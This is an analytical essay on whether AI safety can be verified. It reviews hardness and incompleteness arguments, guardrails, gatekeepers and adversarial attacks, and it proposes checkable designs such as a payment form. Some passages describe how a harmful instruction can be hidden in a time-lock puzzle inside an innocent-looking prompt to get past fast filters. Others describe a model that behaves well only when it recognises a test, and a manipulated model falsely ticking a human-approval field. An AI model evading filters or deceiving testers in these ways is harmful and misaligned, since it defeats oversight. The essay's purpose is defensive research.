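Random testing can distinguish a system that never fails from one whose failure rate exceeds a fixed tolerance. By the rule of three, a tolerance of one in a billion requires about three billion tests without a failure, however long the inputs are. At a thousand tests per second, that takes about five weeks. Deciding exactly whether the failure rate exceeds a threshold can still be very hard, because it amounts to counting the unsafe inputs, but testers rarely need that precision.

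Yao has a better point about the amount of testing required. A system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days. To fail only once a century, it would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10 trillion. Testing for that rate would take 300 years with one copy of the system, or about four months with 1,000 copies. This may be impractical, but the amount of testing grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated failure rate, and is unrelated to coNP-completeness.

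Yao tries to use a general theorem to extend impossibility results for perfect safety to systems with a small error. The proof treats the systems with an error of at most ε as a subset of those with a smaller error, when the reverse is true. Yao's experiment also counts against the claim that such systems have zero volume among all possible ones. If their volume were zero, a random sample should contain none, but 186 of the 50,000 simple linear systems sampled (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%.

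Tolerating a small failure rate does not help against an attacker who can choose the inputs. Yao's second step, which requires safety on every input, is therefore reasonable for systems that face attackers, and the coNP-completeness result applies in full to those systems.

### From the theorem to a particular model

The theorem applies to a family of systems as a whole, so a verifier may still answer the question quickly for a particular system. Verifiers often do so for small networks, but cryptographic constructions can be used to deliberately build networks that are hard to verify. It is not known whether a given large language model is hard to verify in this sense.

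Yao also treats the system as given, but a developer can design it to be easy to check. Suppose that y is the output of an arbitrary ReLU network and that outputs of at least 0.6 are unsafe. The developer adds a final step that computes

z = y − max(0, y − 0.5).

z equals y if y is at most 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. z is therefore never unsafe, and this one-line proof works for a network of any size. The original network may encode an extremely hard formula, but the verifier never has to solve it. The proof works only because a simple inequality defines the unsafe outputs, and no such inequality separates texts that help someone build a weapon from texts that don't.

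*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a more general version of this idea. In the paper's setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper needs a checkable rule that admits every program it must admit and no forbidden one, but it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. The eBPF verifier works this way when it checks small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

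A simple rule can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that admits a program only if it does not contain the forbidden operation. The test covered all machines of a simple kind with three to five internal states. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five.

Yao's argument also assumes that the verifier works alone. With proof-carrying code, the developer supplies a proof of safety along with the program, and the recipient only has to check it. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it takes time roughly proportional to its length. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, but the developer only needs one useful network that has one.

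*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) objects that such methods only choose a position within a trade-off, because no verifier can be fast, approve every safe system and never approve an unsafe one. This is correct, but a developer may be willing to accept a verifier that rejects some safe systems. Hardness theorems do not answer the open question of whether any system that can pass such a verifier is as capable as the best unverified models.

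### Adversaries that seek out hard cases

Yao replies that the worst case is the relevant one for advanced AI, because a powerful optimiser searches for edge cases and exploits them rather than choosing inputs at random, so any deployment can turn into a worst case.

The reply is only partly right about searching for triggers. An adversary searching for an unsafe input to a given model faces the same NP-complete problem as a tester. If the adversary can find the input with an optimiser, a tester with a similar optimiser and enough computation could often have found it first. The exceptions are adversaries with an advantage, such as the person who planted the trigger.

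An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses a different problem. Ordinary use triggers its unsafe behaviour, so finding a trigger requires no hard search, but the tests do not include ordinary use.

The reply is much stronger when the adversary can create the hard case. Suppose a gatekeeper must decide whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within T steps. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the gatekeeper approves it and does nothing if the gatekeeper refuses. A gatekeeper that answers well before step T is therefore wrong about this program.

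Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, the gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full time was right and the other seven were wrong. Such hard cases are easy to write on purpose but rare among random programs. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could determine.

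A gatekeeper that refuses every program it can't verify as safe never admits an unsafe one. An adversary can still make it waste time or refuse harmless programs, which may make it useless.

This defence fails if the hard cases look like ordinary ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how that can happen with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in the puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The language model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from innocent ones, so it would have to block innocent prompts too in order to stop the attack.

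The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, and it concerns a specially constructed model and a filter that has no access to the model's weights while in use. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for filters that check outputs, but it applies only when the harm is hard to recognise. If a quick test can identify harmful outputs, as the definition of the trigger problem requires, an output filter can run that test.

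Yao also tries to prove that some hidden failures survive every alignment method that preserves a system's capabilities. In the example, a secret key determines which inputs cause a catastrophe, but about half of all inputs cause one, so a tester would need only two random inputs on average to find one.

### Arguments from incompleteness

Two other arguments use Kolmogorov complexity and would apply even to a verifier with unlimited computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

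Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that a sound formal proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements, can't prove "K(x) > n" for any string x once n is large enough. If it could, a program could search all possible proofs until it found one of "K(x) > n" for some x, then output that x. The program only has to contain the rules of the proof system and the number n, so its length is a constant plus about log n. For large n, this is less than n, so a program shorter than n outputs x, which contradicts "K(x) > n".

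*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this to AI safety. A string x encodes an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes that the verifier is a sound proof system whose proofs a program can list. He or she also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length comply, so there are compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity.

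Hasan proves that for large n, the verifier can't prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. This conclusion does not follow, because the verifier fails to prove K(x) > n, and a safety verifier only needs to prove P(x).

Suppose the policy limits a car's speed to 50 km/h, the input is a camera image containing a million bits of random noise, and the output is 40 km/h. No proof system of moderate size can prove that this case has high complexity, but comparing 40 with 50 proves that it complies. In general, if a program can decide whether each case complies, a record of the program's run on a case proves whether that case complies.

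Hasan recommends that every output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the supposed impossibility result, because if complex cases had no proofs, there would be none to attach. The real advantage is that checking one output can take less computation than verifying the whole system. For example, a route planner could output a route together with a calculation showing that the route stays two metres from every known obstacle. Checking that route may take milliseconds even if nobody can verify the planner.

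In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Chaitin's method to argue that some prompts will always get past an AI system's guardrails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

Vassilev assumes that prompts can have any length and that a policy forbids infinitely many of them. The theorem is that no checker can verify every true statement related to the forbidden prompts. The proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. This statement is about the prompt's complexity, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. The proof does not show that a guardrail ever gets this wrong. It even uses an algorithm that goes through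 the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can recognise them.

A simple counterexample is a chatbot that answers 100 approved questions and blocks every other prompt. Its guardrail is finite and no attack gets through, although Chaitin's theorem still applies to the prompts it blocks. Such a chatbot is of little use, so a correct theorem about the limits of guardrails has to account for usefulness as well as safety.

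Vassilev has a second theorem for models with a finite context window, but its proof has another gap. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about algorithm length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev treats the checker's failure to prove this false statement as confirming the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the only obstacle is their enormous number.

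*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* correctly shows that if a program's danger depends on what it computes, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. A finite list of banned programs can't even block every dangerous one, because there are infinitely many, but a finite rule can cover infinitely many programs.

Pérez-Acle shows that for any sound set of rules that takes n bits to write down, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rules never approve. The program searches for a proof of its own approval and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Because sound rules never approve an unsafe program, the search never succeeds and the program stays safe.

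Vassilev advises organisations to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice does not depend on the theorem, and experience supports it better than the proof does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

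### Does hardness also protect against attackers?

If triggers are hard to find, attackers should have trouble finding them too. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare the attacker's problem with the defender's for ReLU classifiers:

| Task | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a given classifier | there is a nearby input that gets a different answer | NP-complete |
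| Train a classifier to resist attacks at one input | there are weights such that every nearby input gets the same answer | Sigma-2-complete |

The defender's problem is one level higher because the chosen weights have to withstand every possible attack. The theorem restricts the defender to a specified set of weights, since otherwise the defender could set all the weights to zero, which would make the classifier perfectly robust but useless. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences, though they note that the theorem covers only worst cases.

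A defender can reverse the difference in computational difficulty between attack and defence by checking inputs as they arrive. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags it for review if any input within a distance ε gets a different answer. For example, if a classifier answers A for numbers below 5 and B for numbers from 5 upwards, and ε is 1, Counter-Attack flags inputs between 4 and 6. An attacker who moves an input from 4.2 to 5.2 changes the answer to B, but Counter-Attack flags 5.2 because 4.2 is within ε of it and gets the answer A.

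No attack within distance ε can get past this check. To evade it with a larger change, an attacker must find an input that gets a wrong answer and whose neighbours all get the same wrong answer. That problem is Sigma-2-complete. Running the defence is only NP-hard, but it has to be done for every input. In the example, however, moving the input from 4.2 to 6.2 is enough to evade the check, and Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when the attacker can make changes much larger than ε. The defence also flags legitimate inputs near the boundary.

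Marro and Lombardi also tested whether hardness slows attackers down in practice. They ran seven fast attacks, including random noise, on about 2,300 images of handwritten digits and the same number of small colour photographs. They then used a solver to find the exact minimum change needed to fool each network, and compared the attacks' results with it. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 weights. On average, the smallest change the attacks found was 4.09% larger than the minimum for digits and 2.21% larger for photographs.

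The exact comparison took about 45,000 hours of processor time. A faster version of the attacks ran in about eight hours on one desktop computer and came within 4.65% and 2.04% of the minimum on average. For these networks, NP-completeness gave the defender almost no protection. However, Marro and Lombardi excluded 12% of the digit cases and 16% of the photograph cases, which may have been the hardest ones, because the solver did not find a proven minimum. They also measured the largest change to any pixel, so the results do not show how close fast attacks come to the smallest number of changed features.

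Worst-case hardness is weak protection because an attacker doesn't need a method that always works. An attacker whose method works on one model in ten can try it on many models, but a developer needs a guarantee for one particular model. Reliable protection requires problems that are hard on average, as in the classifier that checks digital signatures.

### What the tractable cases make possible

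Developers can use the tractable cases by passing important decisions through a component small enough to check. Suppose a language model reads invoices and emails, but can request a payment only by filling in a form with 20 yes/no fields. A decision list with short rules then approves or rejects the payment. A tester can run the list on all 1,048,576 possible forms and prove, for example, that it never approves a payment to a new recipient without human approval.

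This proof holds for any set of documents the language model has read, however large and including any that might manipulate it, as long as the form is the only way to make a payment. With more fields, exhaustive testing becomes impossible, but if k is small, the algorithm for short rules can still find a smallest trigger or prove that none of size k exists.

The proof does not show that the form is accurate. A manipulated model could tick "approved by a human" when nobody has approved the payment. The developer can prevent this by filling in that field from a digital signature instead of the model's output, and by taking the recipient's status from the bank's records. The signature is a certificate that the payment system can check quickly for each payment.

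Pérez-Acle gives similar advice for writing safety requirements. The requirement "the system publishes a signed approval before acting" is easier to certify than "the system never acts improperly", because a finite record can show that the approval came first.

The guarantee also covers only what passes through the form. If the model can also send the recipient a free-text message, the proof about payments still holds as long as the rules ignore the message, but it does not cover the message itself.
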